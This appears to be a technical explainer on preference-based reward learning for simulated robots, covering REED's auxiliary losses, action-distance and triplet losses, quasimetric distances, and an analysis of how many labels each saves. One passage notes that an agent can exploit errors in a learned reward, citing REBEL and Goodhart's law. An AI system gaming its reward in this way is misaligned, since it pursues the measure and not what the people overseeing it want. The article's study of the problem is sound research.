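The contrastive loss also penalises collapse. If all four vectors are identical, every cosine is 1, the correct prediction has a share of one third, and the loss is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. With the minibatches of 128 transitions used for quadruped-walk, the loss under collapse would be $\ln 255 = 5.54$.

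A drawback is that the loss treats every other state in the minibatch as a wrong answer, even one almost identical to the true next state. If a robot arm barely moves for a hundred steps, the loss pushes those steps apart, although a person would probably judge them all to be the same.

### The training schedule

As in PEBBLE, the agent first explores without labels, here for 9,000 steps. From then on, training pauses every 20,000 steps on walker-walk and cheetah-run, every 30,000 on quadruped-walk and every 5,000 on Meta-World. With a total of 50 labels, the teacher answers five questions per pause. Metcalf and colleagues use this order of steps:

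1. Add all transitions in the replay buffer to the dataset for the auxiliary task.
2. Train the shared encoders and the auxiliary layers on minibatches from that dataset.
3. Copy the weights of the shared encoders to the reward model.
4. Choose pairs of segments by disagreement sampling and collect the teacher's labels.
5. Train the reward model on the preference labels and recompute the rewards in the buffer.

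The policy then trains on the new rewards until the next pause. Each of the three reward networks in the ensemble has its own auxiliary network.

Step 4 uses new encoders with a reward head that was trained on the older embedding during the previous pause. If the auxiliary training has changed the embedding a lot, some of the disagreement between the three networks may come from this mismatch.

Step 5 of REED can be implemented in two ways. The paper's text describes a linear layer that learns the preferences from the embedding, but its pseudocode runs PEBBLE's usual update on the whole reward model and doesn't freeze the encoders. The difference matters in cases like the wet floor in the corridor, where training on labels can't correct a frozen encoder. The pseudocode also copies weights in only one direction, so step 3, taken literally, would overwrite any changes that training on labels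 had made to the encoders at the previous pause.

For numerical states, the auxiliary training uses these settings:

| Task | Learning rate | Epochs per update | Minibatch size | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, cheetah-run | 0.001 | 20 | 12 | SGD |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.0001 | 20 | 128 | Adam |
| Button-press | 0.0001 | 10 | 128 | Adam |
| Sweep-into | 0.00005 | 5 | 256 | Adam |

For images, the learning rate is 0.0001 and the number of epochs is 5 on every task.

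Metcalf and colleagues list the extra computing time as a limitation. On walker-walk, the buffer holds about 200,000 transitions after 200,000 steps. If an epoch is one pass over the buffer, each of the three networks takes about 333,000 gradient steps at a single pause, with 20 epochs in minibatches of 12.

The robot-arm tasks get fewer epochs because their observations are very similar. The average cosine similarity between states in the buffer was 0.9, or 0.7 for images. Training repeatedly on near-duplicates can overfit the reward model to the auxiliary task and make its preference predictions less accurate. On sweep-into, Metcalf and colleagues therefore ran the auxiliary training only at every fifth update of the reward model.

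With numerical states, REED predicts one step ahead. Metcalf and colleagues tried longer horizons and found no real difference. With images, they kept one step for the walking tasks but used five for Meta-World, where successive images differ too little for a one-step prediction to teach the encoder much. Longer horizons also helped in image-based experiments by Schwarzer and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues. Perhaps they don't help with numerical states because those states usually include speeds, so a single step already shows where the robot is heading.

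### Why it might save labels

Metcalf and colleagues had three hypotheses about why predicting the next state should help. One is that people judge outcomes. Someone who watches a robot stumble probably reacts to the stumble, not to the joint forces that caused it. PEBBLE's reward model scores each state and action without any information about what follows, so it has to learn from the labels which actions lead to a stumble.

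If people judge actions by their outcomes, predicting the next state should help more than an auxiliary task that uses the same observations but ignores what follows them. It should help less when people care about the action itself, such as how much force the robot uses. Experiments with simulated teachers can't show whether people judge outcomes, because those teachers compute their answers from a fixed reward formula.

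Metcalf and colleagues also expect a reward model to generalise better across states and actions with similar outcomes. For example, if two different combinations of joint forces both put the robot's left foot on the ground, a label on one should also apply to the other. If they are right, the gain should be largest when labels are few and shrink once the labels cover most kinds of behaviour.

The loss encourages such sharing but doesn't enforce it. On walker-walk, all layers between the embedding and the loss are linear, and the narrowest has five outputs, so the loss depends on only five weighted sums of the embedding's 256 numbers. The embeddings of two actions with the same outcome can differ in every other respect, and the reward head can use those differences. This also weakens the earlier argument that each coordinate of the next state works like a separate training task, since there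 are at most five such tasks here.

The reward model changes at every pause, and the policy has to adapt each time. The remaining hypothesis is that an encoder trained on every transition in the buffer makes these changes smaller, so the reward for a given transition varies less from one update to the next.

Metcalf and colleagues measured this variance for the distillation version on walker-walk and quadruped-walk, with ten runs per setting. REED's rewards varied less than PEBBLE's with few labels, but the difference was small from 500 labels upwards. That fits the hypothesis, but stable rewards can still be wrong, since a reward model that gives everything the same score has no variance.

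Metcalf and colleagues therefore also froze the finished reward models and trained new policies on them from scratch. Because the rewards were frozen, stability can't explain any difference between the resulting policies. Policies trained on REED's rewards still did better than those trained on PEBBLE's, which suggests that REED's rewards were better. On walker-walk, though, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the ones that had trained alongside the reward model. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because the reward models, with or without REED, had overfitted to the transitions of the original run.

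## How is a reward model trained to predict the number of steps between states?

*Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) trains the reward model's embedding to reflect how many steps the agent takes to get from one state to another. These states may be much further apart than those in REED, whose auxiliary task predicts one step ahead, or five for some camera images.

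One paper adds a second loss to PEBBLE, which lets unlabelled trajectories change the rewards directly. In its tests on a four-legged walker and a sweeping task, training with both losses beat plain PEBBLE.

### Action distance

The *action distance* from one state to another is the expected number of actions a given policy takes to get there. It depends on both the policy and the environment.

In the U-shaped corridor of twelve cells, cells 6 and 9 are three steps apart, but the number of steps a robot takes to get from one to the other depends heavily on its policy. Suppose one robot steps forwards or backwards at random, and another steps towards cell 12 nine times out of ten. Both turn round when they reach an end.

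| Robot | Expected steps from cell 6 to cell 9 | Expected steps from cell 9 to cell 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shortest route | 3 | 3 |
| Moves at random | 39 | 27 |
| Moves towards cell 12 with 90% probability | 3.75 | About 149,000 |

The reward model learns to estimate these expectations from recorded trajectories, so nobody has to compute them. Each training example is a pair of states from the same trajectory, at steps $i$ and $j$ with $j > i$, and the target is $j - i$. For states at steps 112 and 120, the target is 8. Each target is only one sample of the action distance, but a network that minimises squared error over many similar pairs learns to predict roughly their average target. An episode with 1,000 states contains 499,500 pairs, but they provide much less information than 499,500 independent measurements because most of them cover overlapping parts of the same trajectory.

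As the table shows, the step counts go out of date when the policy changes. Metcalf and colleagues can train REED on every transition in the buffer, since the result of an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. Verma and colleagues take their pairs only from the last $k$ trajectories, so that the counts roughly match the current policy. They don't give a value for $k$. A smaller $k$ keeps the counts closer to the current policy but covers fewer of the states that the reward model has to score.

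### The action-distance loss

The embedding here is the output of the reward model's penultimate layer, so a single layer turns it into the reward. If $e(s)$ is the embedding of state $s$ and $d$ is the counted number of steps, the loss is

$$L_a = \text{average of } \big(\|e(s_i) - e(s_j)\|^2 - d\big)^2$$

over all sampled pairs. Suppose two states are 8 steps apart and their embeddings are (0, 0) and (1, 2). The squared distance between the embeddings is 1 + 4 = 5, so the loss is (5 − 8)² = 9, and training pushes the embeddings apart. The loss would be zero if the second embedding were (2, 2).

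Verma and colleagues' formula embeds only a state, but they keep the architecture of PEBBLE's reward model, which takes a state and an action together. Presumably the network also receives the action recorded with that state.

This loss can't collapse the way REED's distillation loss can, because its target is the number of steps counted from the recording, which training can't change. If every state had the same embedding, the pair in the example would still have a loss of 64.

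Verma and colleagues train the reward model on a weighted sum:

$$L = 1 \cdot L_{\text{pref}} + 0.5 \cdot L_t + 3 \cdot L_a$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss and $L_t$ is the triplet loss, described below. All three losses train the network at the same time, so the preference labels can correct the embedding when it lacks something the person cares about, which they can't do in the frozen version of REED.

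Verma and colleagues chose the weights to bring the three losses to a similar scale, which is hard to reconcile with raw step counts. An untrained reward model has a preference loss of about 0.69. For $3 L_a$ to be about the same size, the average squared error would have to be about 0.23, an error of roughly half a step. For states dozens of steps apart, an untrained embedding would be wrong by dozens of steps. Perhaps they rescaled the counts, sampled only nearby states, or compared the losses later in training. Anyone who reimplements the method with raw counts should check that the action-distance loss isn't so large that the preference labels have little effect on training.

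### The triplet loss and its assumption

The action-distance loss requires no assumption about what the person wants, whereas the triplet loss relies on the assumption that the person would prefer any trajectory nobody has asked about. Verma and colleagues themselves call this choice "paternalistic".

The loss takes one unlabelled trajectory $\tau$ and a labelled pair, in which the person preferred $\tau_g$ to $\tau_b$. The reward model scores every step of each, which gives three lists of rewards, written $R(\tau)$, $R(\tau_g)$ and $R(\tau_b)$. With both distances squared, as is common for triplet losses, the loss is

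$$L_t = \text{average of } \max\big(0,\ \|R(\tau) - R(\tau_g)\|^2 - \|R(\tau) - R(\tau_b)\|^2 + m\big)$$

The loss is zero once the unlabelled trajectory's rewards are closer to those of the preferred trajectory than to those of the rejected one, by at least a margin $m$. For example, suppose each trajectory has three steps, and the model gives every step 0.6 in the preferred trajectory, 0 in the rejected one and 0.2 in the unlabelled one. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.48 − 0.12 + 0.5 = 0.86. If the unlabelled trajectory's rewards rise to 0.5 per step, the loss falls to zero.

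An earlier method, SURF, also uses unlabelled behaviour, but it has the reward model label the pairs and then trains it on those pseudo-labels. Verma and colleagues object that a yes-or-no label discards the size of the predicted difference in reward. Their own loss avoids this, but it assumes that the unlabelled behaviour is good, which is often false. The buffer still holds behaviour from the exploration phase, when the agent mostly moves aimlessly. About half of the segments that the teacher sees lose their comparison, and there is no reason to think that the unseen ones are all better.

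The assumption becomes more plausible later in training, once the policy has learned from the labels. Restricting the triplet loss to recent trajectories would therefore make sense, but Verma and colleagues apply it to the whole buffer and restrict only the action-distance loss to the last $k$ trajectories.

The loss also compares the lists position by position. If two equally good walks are half a stride out of step, their lists can be quite different, and the loss then treats the walks as dissimilar.

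### What the policy reveals about the goal

Step counts from random exploration would be enough to teach the reward model which states are close together. The current policy is used because, when the person wants the agent to reach some goal, the policy has been learning to go there, so its behaviour also carries information about where the goal probably is. This reason comes from the abstract of *Exploiting Action Distances for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, which Verma lists as a later version of the first paper.

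In the corridor, suppose the labels so far have taught the robot to move towards cell 12 nine times out of ten. From cell 6, it would then take about 7.5 steps on average to reach cell 12, but nearly nine billion to reach cell 1. The goal is recognisable as the state that the robot reaches quickly from everywhere. Predicting the next state doesn't help identify the goal, because a step forwards from cell 6 leads to cell 7 whichever end the robot is heading for.

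The formula in the first paper loses most of this information, though. A robot walking straight to cell 12 gets from cell 6 to cell 9 in three steps, and a robot walking straight to cell 1 gets from cell 9 to cell 6 in three steps. The loss gives both robots the same target because the distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions. To distinguish the two goals, the model would need a distance that depends on direction. The abstract of the later version describes a "distance to goal measure" but gives no formula, so it's unclear from the abstract whether that measure depends on direction.

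The policy's behaviour also can't add information about the person's wishes beyond what the labels contain, however the reward model measures distance, because the policy learned about the goal from the reward model, which learned about it from the labels. But it can add the results of acting on that information. If a few labels have trained the reward model to rate a drawer pulled out by two centimetres above a closed one, a policy trained on this reward may reach a fully open drawer, which no labelled segment showed. The step counts then connect that state with the ones on the way to it.

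The abstract's claim is limited to goal-oriented preferences, and the later version's experiments use six goal-oriented tasks from Meta-World. Wanting a robot to walk smoothly is not a goal-oriented preference, because the person has no single state in mind for the robot to reach.

### Squared or plain distance

Verma and colleagues write that the Euclidean distance between two embeddings should reflect the action distance, but their formula squares the Euclidean distance. The exponent may be a misprint, since their triplet formula as printed squares only one of its two distances. But the embeddings would be very different with and without the exponent.

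Let $e_0, e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the embeddings of successive states on a trajectory, and let $u_i = e_i - e_{i-1}$ be the step between two neighbours. Suppose the squared form fits every count exactly, so $\|e_i - e_j\|^2 = |i - j|$. Each single step then has length 1. Two consecutive steps together must have a squared length of 2, so

$$\|u_1 + u_2\|^2 = 1 + 1 + 2\,u_1 \cdot u_2 = 2$$

and therefore $u_1 \cdot u_2 = 0$, which means that the two steps are at right angles. The same holds for any two steps. For $j > i$, the dot product follows from four of the squared distances:

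$$u_i \cdot u_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(j-i+1) + (j-i-1) - (j-i) - (j-i)\big] = 0$$

Every step is at right angles to every other step, so a trajectory of $n$ steps needs $n$ dimensions. An embedding of 256 numbers, the size REED uses for walker-walk, could exactly fit at most 256 steps.

With the plain distance, an exact fit requires $\|e_i - e_j\| = |i - j|$. The path from $e_0$ to $e_n$ then has length $n$, the same as the straight line between them. This is only possible if all the states lie on that line, so one dimension is enough.

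With the straight-line embedding, a single answer preferring cell 9 to cell 4 was enough to rank all 66 pairs of cells in the corridor correctly. With the squared version, training a linear head from zero on the same answer changes the reward only along the five steps between those cells, so cells 1 to 4 tie with one another, as do cells 9 to 12. The model ranks 54 pairs correctly and leaves 12 tied, and a robot in cell 9 gains no reward by going on to cell 12. A comparison of cell 12 with cell 1 would have ranked all the pairs correctly, so the choice of which pairs the teacher labels matters more with the squared version.

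In return, the squared version can represent more kinds of preference. Because every step has its own dimension, a linear head can give the wet cell 7 a low reward without changing the reward of any other cell, which is impossible when the cells lie on a straight line. The squared version also represents forks better. Suppose three rooms A, B and C each lie one step from a central hall, and two steps from each other. The plain distance would have to put the hall halfway between A and B and also halfway between A and C, so B and C would coincide. The squared version can place the hall at (0, 0, 0) and the rooms at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where the squared distances match every step count.

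If a task has a single route to the goal, a reward model trained on very few labels would probably do better with the plain distance. This is less clear for tasks with many branches, and in either case a trained network won't fit the step counts exactly.

*Auxiliary Reward Generation with Transition Distance Representation Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the plain distance, which is meant to be proportional to the number of steps between states. The paper illustrates the need for this with a robot arm that places a nut on a bolt. In a successful attempt, the arm is closer to finishing at step 136 than at step 104, but in raw coordinates the state at step 104 is nearer to the final one.

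Their network learns to place each state close to the ones that follow within a fixed number of steps, and at least a distance of 1 from those in the next window of the same length, instead of predicting the step counts themselves. This avoids the problem of scale, since a state 300 steps away isn't in either window unless the windows are very long. They use the resulting distance as an extra reward for the agent, not to train a reward model on labels.

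### Detours and repeated movements

A step count depends on the route the agent took. If a robot goes from cell 6 back to cell 3 and then to cell 9, the recording shows nine steps between cells 6 and 9. For a policy that often takes detours, nine may be a fair sample of the action distance. But much of the detour is unrelated to the corridor's layout, and the policy may stop taking it after the next update.

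The sampling can also exaggerate the distance when the policy takes no detours. The distance is defined by how long the agent takes to reach a state, but the training pairs include every later visit to that state. If a robot arm presses a button and then stays still for 100 steps, the states at the start and end of the wait are nearly identical, but the training target for their distance is 100 steps.

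Step counts are less informative for walking because the same postures recur. Suppose a robot repeats the same stride every 20 steps, and its state consists only of its joint angles and speeds. Two postures half a stride apart recur at gaps of 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 990 steps. If training draws pairs evenly from a whole 1,000-step episode, the average target is between 327 and 340 for any two postures in the stride, including a posture and its own repetition. The counts therefore contain almost no information about the stride. Sampling only pairs less than half a stride apart would avoid this, but Verma and colleagues don't mention such a limit.

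In *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025) instead learn the *minimum action distance*, the smallest number of actions any policy could take to get from one state to another. For cells 6 and 9 it's 3, whatever the robot usually does. Each recorded count is an upper limit on this distance, because the recording shows a route of that length. So the network's predictions should depend mostly on the lowest counts.

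MadDist measures the error in the learned distance relative to the step count, so an error of 3 matters more for a count of 3 than for a count of 9. It also adds a penalty whenever the learned distance exceeds the count, for pairs of states up to a chosen number of steps apart. An earlier method, PlanDist, uses an ordinary squared error with a similar penalty.

Suppose one recording puts two states 3 steps apart and another puts them 9 steps apart. The losses then have their minimum at these distances:

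| Loss | Best-fitting distance |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 6 |
| Squared error, with a penalty of weight 10 for exceeding a count | 3.5 |
| Relative squared error | 3.6 |
| Relative squared error, with a penalty of weight 1 for exceeding a count | 3.07 |

Since the minimum action distance doesn't depend on the policy, old trajectories remain valid, and a reward model could use the whole buffer instead of the last $k$ trajectories. But it would lose the information about the goal that the policy is meant to provide in the later paper. The measure also ignores how likely an action is to succeed. If pushing a door opens it once in a hundred attempts, the room behind it counts as one action away, although getting there takes 100 pushes on average.

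### States that no trajectory connects

The action-distance loss does not constrain the distance between two states that never occur in the same trajectory. If one episode runs from cell 1 to cell 6 and another from cell 7 to cell 12, the loss places the cells within each episode correctly but does not fix the distances between the two groups, so cell 12 could end up right beside cell 1.

When two trajectories share a state, the triangle inequality limits how many steps the model can predict between a state on one and a state on the other. If the model uses the distance between embeddings to predict that A is 8 steps from B and B is 8 steps from C, its prediction for A and C can't exceed 16. The squared distance doesn't satisfy this inequality, so it would allow a prediction as high as 32.

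MadDist also draws random pairs of states from the whole dataset and pushes them apart up to a maximum distance, because an upper limit alone doesn't stop unrelated states from being too close. States connected by a recorded trajectory then stay close together, while others move apart. A variant uses the learned distances as targets. It sets the distance from a state to a random other state to one more than the distance to that same state from the next state on the trajectory. This can join parts of several trajectories into a route that no agent has taken.

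Pushing states apart carries some risk for a reward model, because the agent may not have tried the short route between two states yet. The model would then learn to treat them as unrelated. Only more exploration can fix this, since no loss can recover a connection that is missing from the data.

### Steps that can't be undone

The number of steps between two states can depend on the direction. For example, a robot can fall off a ledge in one step but may need many steps to climb back, if it can climb at all. The distance between two embeddings, squared or not, is the same in both directions, so it can't match both step counts.

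Steccanella and colleagues test this on a standard grid world called CliffWalking, where the agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff and returns to the start if it falls. On the usual grid of 4 by 12 cells, the shortest walk from the start to the last cell above the cliff takes 11 steps, but the way back takes only one, because the agent can step off the cliff. If both trips are equally common in the data, the best-fitting symmetric distance is 6, which is wrong by 5 steps each way.

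They use a *quasimetric* instead, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but can differ by direction. The simplest version subtracts the second embedding from the first, replaces negative numbers with zero, and takes a weighted average of the maximum and the mean of the results. With equal weights, the distance from (3, 1) to (1, 2) is 1.5, since the differences become 2 and 0. In the other direction, they become 0 and 1, so the distance is 0.75.

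To see whether better distances lead to better behaviour, Steccanella and colleagues gave them to a simple planner. It uses an exact simulator to try out random action sequences and judges them by how close they bring the agent to the goal. PlanDist-Simple is PlanDist with its symmetric distance replaced by the quasimetric. The numbers are success rates:

| Method | Large maze, long routes | Large maze, short pieces of routes | Four-legged robot in a maze, random movement |
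|---|---|---|---|
| PlanDist | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| PlanDist-Simple | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| MadDist | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The quasimetric alone helped when the data contained long routes, but hurt when the planner had to combine short pieces or learn from random movement. MadDist's other loss terms improved the results in those last two cases. These mazes have no ledges, so the experiments couldn't show the quasimetric's main advantage. None of the experiments used preference labels.

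A planner that steers by distance can fail if it gets the direction wrong. This probably matters less to a reward model, because the agent is never given the distance. The reward head can still score the top of the ledge above the bottom, even if the embedding puts them close together. It needs larger weights to do so, since the reward difference between two states can't exceed the length of the weight vector times the distance between their embeddings. The same is true of sweeping an object into a hole. The object may be one step from falling in but hard to get out again, and the person cares a great deal about whether it has fallen in.

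Some camera-based methods compute rewards from embeddings trained to keep neighbouring video frames close together. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, 2025) notes that these rewards assume distance is the same in both directions and can be sensitive to the frame rate. Its own method can learn progress in one direction from the start and goal images it is given. A reward model that learns from preference labels usually has no goal image, so it would need something like the quasimetric instead.

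### Errors that can feed back

The reward model is trained partly on step counts from a policy that was trained on that same reward model. An early mistake in the reward could therefore affect the step counts later used to correct it.

Suppose a few unlucky labels make the reward model favour cell 1, although the person wants the robot at cell 12. The robot soon spends its time in cells 1 to 3, and after $k$ such trajectories the action-distance loss contains no pairs from the rest of the corridor. Training can then change the embeddings of cells 4 to 12 in any way that reduces the other losses. When the person labels a segment near cell 12, the reward model may generalise from that label worse than it would have at the beginning.

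PEBBLE and REED also learn from the states the policy visits, but REED's old transitions remain accurate even if the policy was bad. Action distance uses only recent trajectories, which narrows the data, and its targets also depend on the policy's behavior. If the policy takes a detour because of a wrong reward, the model learns that the states at either end of the detour are far apart.

This can do only limited harm because the action-distance loss doesn't favour any state over another. If the embedding still places the corridor's states in the right order, a single correct comparison can reverse the direction of the reward.

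The triplet loss is more dangerous because it raises the rewards of unlabelled behaviour. The policy then does more of the same, and most of that new behaviour is also unlabelled. If a four-legged robot has learned to thrash about on its back, the loss treats thousands of those clips as preferred. The teacher can reject some of them, but the loss keeps pulling the rewards of the rest towards those of preferred segments. The triplet loss then conflicts with the preference loss, at least until the policy changes.

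An agent can exploit errors in a learned reward even when the reward model is trained without auxiliary losses. *REBEL* (2023) proposes a regularisation method to counter this and relates the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people optimise for it.

Training could weaken the loop by taking some of the pairs from the exploration phase, which comes before the learned reward, or by using the minimum action distance, which doesn't depend on the policy's behavior. It could also drop the triplet loss. The first two changes lose part of the information about the goal, so whether they help depends on how useful that information is. One could test this by training two reward models on the same labels, one with step counts from the current policy and the other with step counts from a fixed set of exploratory trajectories. The feedback is real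 if the current policy's counts help most when the early labels are correct and hurt when they're wrong.

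## How many preference labels do these tasks save?

On three simulated walking tasks, REED with 50 labels matched the normalised return of plain PEBBLE with somewhere between 170 and 950 labels. The saving was much smaller on robot-arm tasks, and at the largest label budget REED did slightly worse than PEBBLE. Verma and colleagues report large gains from action distance, but they tested only one label budget per task, so their results don't show how many labels it saved.

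### Scores on the walking tasks

Metcalf and colleagues trained ten policies per setting, each from a different random seed. On the walking tasks they spread every label budget over ten pauses, so the simulated teacher gives five answers per pause in a 50-label run and 50 in a 500-label run. The questions therefore stop at the same point whatever the budget, after about 200,000 of 500,000 steps on walker-walk and cheetah-run, and after about 300,000 of a million steps on quadruped-walk. With the oracle teacher, which never makes a mistake, the normalised returns were:

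| Task | Method | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah-run | PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
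| Quadruped-walk | PEBBLE | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

REED has the higher mean in every column, and neither loss is clearly better than the other. (The two losses have identical means and standard deviations on walker-walk at 1,000 labels, for all six teachers. That is very unlikely for separate experiments, so one set of numbers is probably a copy of the other.)

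On quadruped-walk, REED scores above 1 with 500 or more labels, so its policies did better over the course of training than the policy trained on the true reward. Metcalf and colleagues also trained new policies on the frozen reward models, and these learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward when the reward model had been trained on more than 200 labels. The learned reward is apparently easier to learn from on this task.

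### Converting scores into labels

A score can be converted into labels by looking up how many labels PEBBLE needs to reach it. On walker-walk, PEBBLE scores 0.59 with 250 labels and 0.74 with 500. REED's distillation version scores 0.66 with 50 labels, which is 7/15 of the way from 0.59 to 0.74. On a straight line between those two points, PEBBLE would need 250 + 250 × 7/15 = 367 labels. The same calculation for the other scores gives these numbers, with the distillation loss first and the contrastive loss second:

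| Task | PEBBLE labels that match 50 with REED | That match 100 | That match 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 370 / 300 | 400 / 680 | 500 / 950 |
| Cheetah-run | 170 / 200 | 190 / 180 | 320 / 240 |
| Quadruped-walk | 650 / 950 | 870 / 680 | 1,500 / over 2,000 |

With 50 labels, the auxiliary losses reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of six to seven on walker-walk, three to four on cheetah-run, and 13 to 19 on quadruped-walk. The geometric mean over the three tasks is about seven for the distillation loss and eight for the contrastive loss. On cheetah-run, the advantage mostly disappears by 200 labels, as expected if unlabelled transitions help most when labels are scarce.

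The quadruped-walk figures are high partly because PEBBLE's own curve is nearly flat there, which makes a small gain in score look like a large saving in labels. PEBBLE scores 0.54 with 200 labels and 0.56 with 500, so a method that scores 0.56 with 200 labels appears to save 300.

The scores also vary a lot between runs. On walker-walk with 50 labels, the standard deviation across the ten seeds is 0.24 for REED's distillation loss and 0.10 for PEBBLE. The standard error of REED's mean is 0.24/√10, or about 0.08. Two standard errors either side of 0.66 give a range from 0.51 to 0.81, and PEBBLE would need about 190 labels to reach the lower score and 830 to reach the higher one. So the true saving could be anywhere from about fourfold to sixteenfold, even if PEBBLE's curve were known exactly. It's much more certain that REED saves some labels, because the gap of 0.45 between the two means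 is more than five times its standard error.

Someone who trains a single robot needs to consider the spread between runs as well as the mean. On quadruped-walk with 50 labels, REED reduced the standard deviation from PEBBLE's 0.26 to 0.16 with the distillation loss and 0.12 with the contrastive loss. On walker-walk and cheetah-run, REED more than doubled the spread, although the scores were much higher.

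These counts exclude any labels used for tuning. Metcalf and colleagues kept PEBBLE's published settings but searched for the settings specific to REED. In a simulator, researchers can use the true reward to see which settings work. With a real person, they would need a new set of answers, or some other way to judge the result, for each setting they tried, and a few trials could use up all the labels saved.

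### The claim of a tenfold saving

In their first paper on REED, from 2022, Metcalf and colleagues claimed a dramatic reduction in labels but did not quantify it. In the later paper, they claimed a reduction of an order of magnitude. According to its abstract, REED with 50 labels performs as well on all three walking tasks as existing methods with 500.

The normalised returns support this on only one of the three tasks. On quadruped-walk, REED scores 0.65 or 0.83 with 50 labels, depending on the loss, and PEBBLE scores 0.56 with 500. With the same label counts, REED's better score on walker-walk is 0.66 against PEBBLE's 0.74, and on cheetah-run it is 0.70 against 0.86. REED with 100 labels scores lower than PEBBLE with 1,000 on all three tasks, but with REED's better loss the gap is at most 0.08 on walker-walk and quadruped-walk.

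Perhaps the claim refers to how well the policies perform at the end of training. A slow start lowers the normalised return, and a 50-label run is bound to start more slowly, because the PEBBLE run with 500 labels already has 50 answers after the first pause, as many as the REED run will get in total. REED's policy could catch up later and still have a lower average. Metcalf and colleagues publish the learning curves only as plots and give no table of final scores, so there are no numbers to confirm this. This reading would also mean that the abstract's sentence mixes two measures, because its percentages are averages over training.

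REED reportedly reaches 83% of the true-reward policy's performance on quadruped-walk and 66% on walker-walk, compared with 38% and 21% for PEBBLE. The 83% seems to contradict the later paper's main results table, which lists only 0.65 and 0.31 for REED on quadruped-walk with 50 labels. The table lists 0.83 for Meta-Reward-Net, a rival method.

The 0.31 is almost certainly a mistake in the table. The same paper's appendix and the 2022 paper both give 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.12 for the contrastive loss. The main table lists the same two numbers under Meta-Reward-Net, so the two entries may have been swapped. The contrastive loss also scored between 0.49 and 0.80 with the other five simulated teachers, and it would be strange for the teacher that never errs to produce by far the worst result. The table's overall mean of 0.64 for the contrastive loss includes the 0.31. Replacing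 it with 0.83 raises the mean to 0.69, against 0.46 for PEBBLE.

So the 83% is a real result, but probably a lucky one. The same loss scored only 0.67 with twice as many labels. It also scored 0.65 with the skip teacher, which differs from the oracle only in discarding a tenth of the questions, and five fewer labels should hardly matter that much. The abstract also combines the contrastive loss's result on quadruped-walk with the distillation loss's result on walker-walk. Choosing one loss in advance would have given 83% on quadruped-walk and 62% on walker-walk with the contrastive loss, or 65% and 66% with the distillation loss.

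### Robot-arm tasks

On Meta-World tasks with numerical states, the distillation loss collapsed, so only the contrastive loss has scores. The last column converts these scores into PEBBLE labels as before.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, contrastive | PEBBLE labels for REED's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 5,300 |
| | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 6,900 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 9,700 |
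| | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 9,700 |
| Sweep-into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 6,800 |
| | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 12,400 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 17,600 |
| | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 18,800 |

On button-press, REED reduces the labels needed about twofold at 2,500 labels, but the saving disappears by 10,000. Even the twofold figure is uncertain, because the gap between the scores of 0.37 and 0.49 is only about 1.2 times its standard error. A reward model with REED's layers but no auxiliary loss also scored 0.58 with the same 2,500 labels. On sweep-into, REED's advantage at 5,000 labels is more than three standard errors and it saves about 60% of the labels, but both methods are still far from the true-reward policy.

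(The stated budgets for button-press don't fit the other settings. A run of 500,000 steps with a pause every 5,000 has about 100 pauses, and at 50 questions per pause the teacher would answer 5,000 questions, not 10,000. The same factor of two applies to every budget, so it doesn't affect the ratios.)

Cutting the number of labels twofold on a task like button-press can save a person more time than cutting it sevenfold on a walking task. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, the roughly 2,800 labels saved on button-press would take two to four hours to produce, and the 250 to 320 saved on walker-walk would take less than half an hour.

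In 2022, Metcalf and colleagues suggested a reason for the small gains. A Meta-World state includes the position of the goal, which changes between episodes but not within them. Each minibatch mixes many episodes, so a network trained with the contrastive loss can rule out most of the wrong next states just by comparing goal positions, and it learns little about how the arm moves. If this is right, drawing each minibatch from a single episode, or hiding the goal position from the auxiliary task, might increase the saving. They tried neither, but they expected larger gains from camera images.

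### Camera images

The gains from images were indeed larger, at least relative to PEBBLE. Metcalf and colleagues repeated the experiments with pictures of 50 by 50 pixels instead of joint readings, again with the oracle teacher:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
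| | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Button-press | 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| | 20,000 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Drawer-open | 2,500 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Door-open | 2,500 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| | 20,000 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

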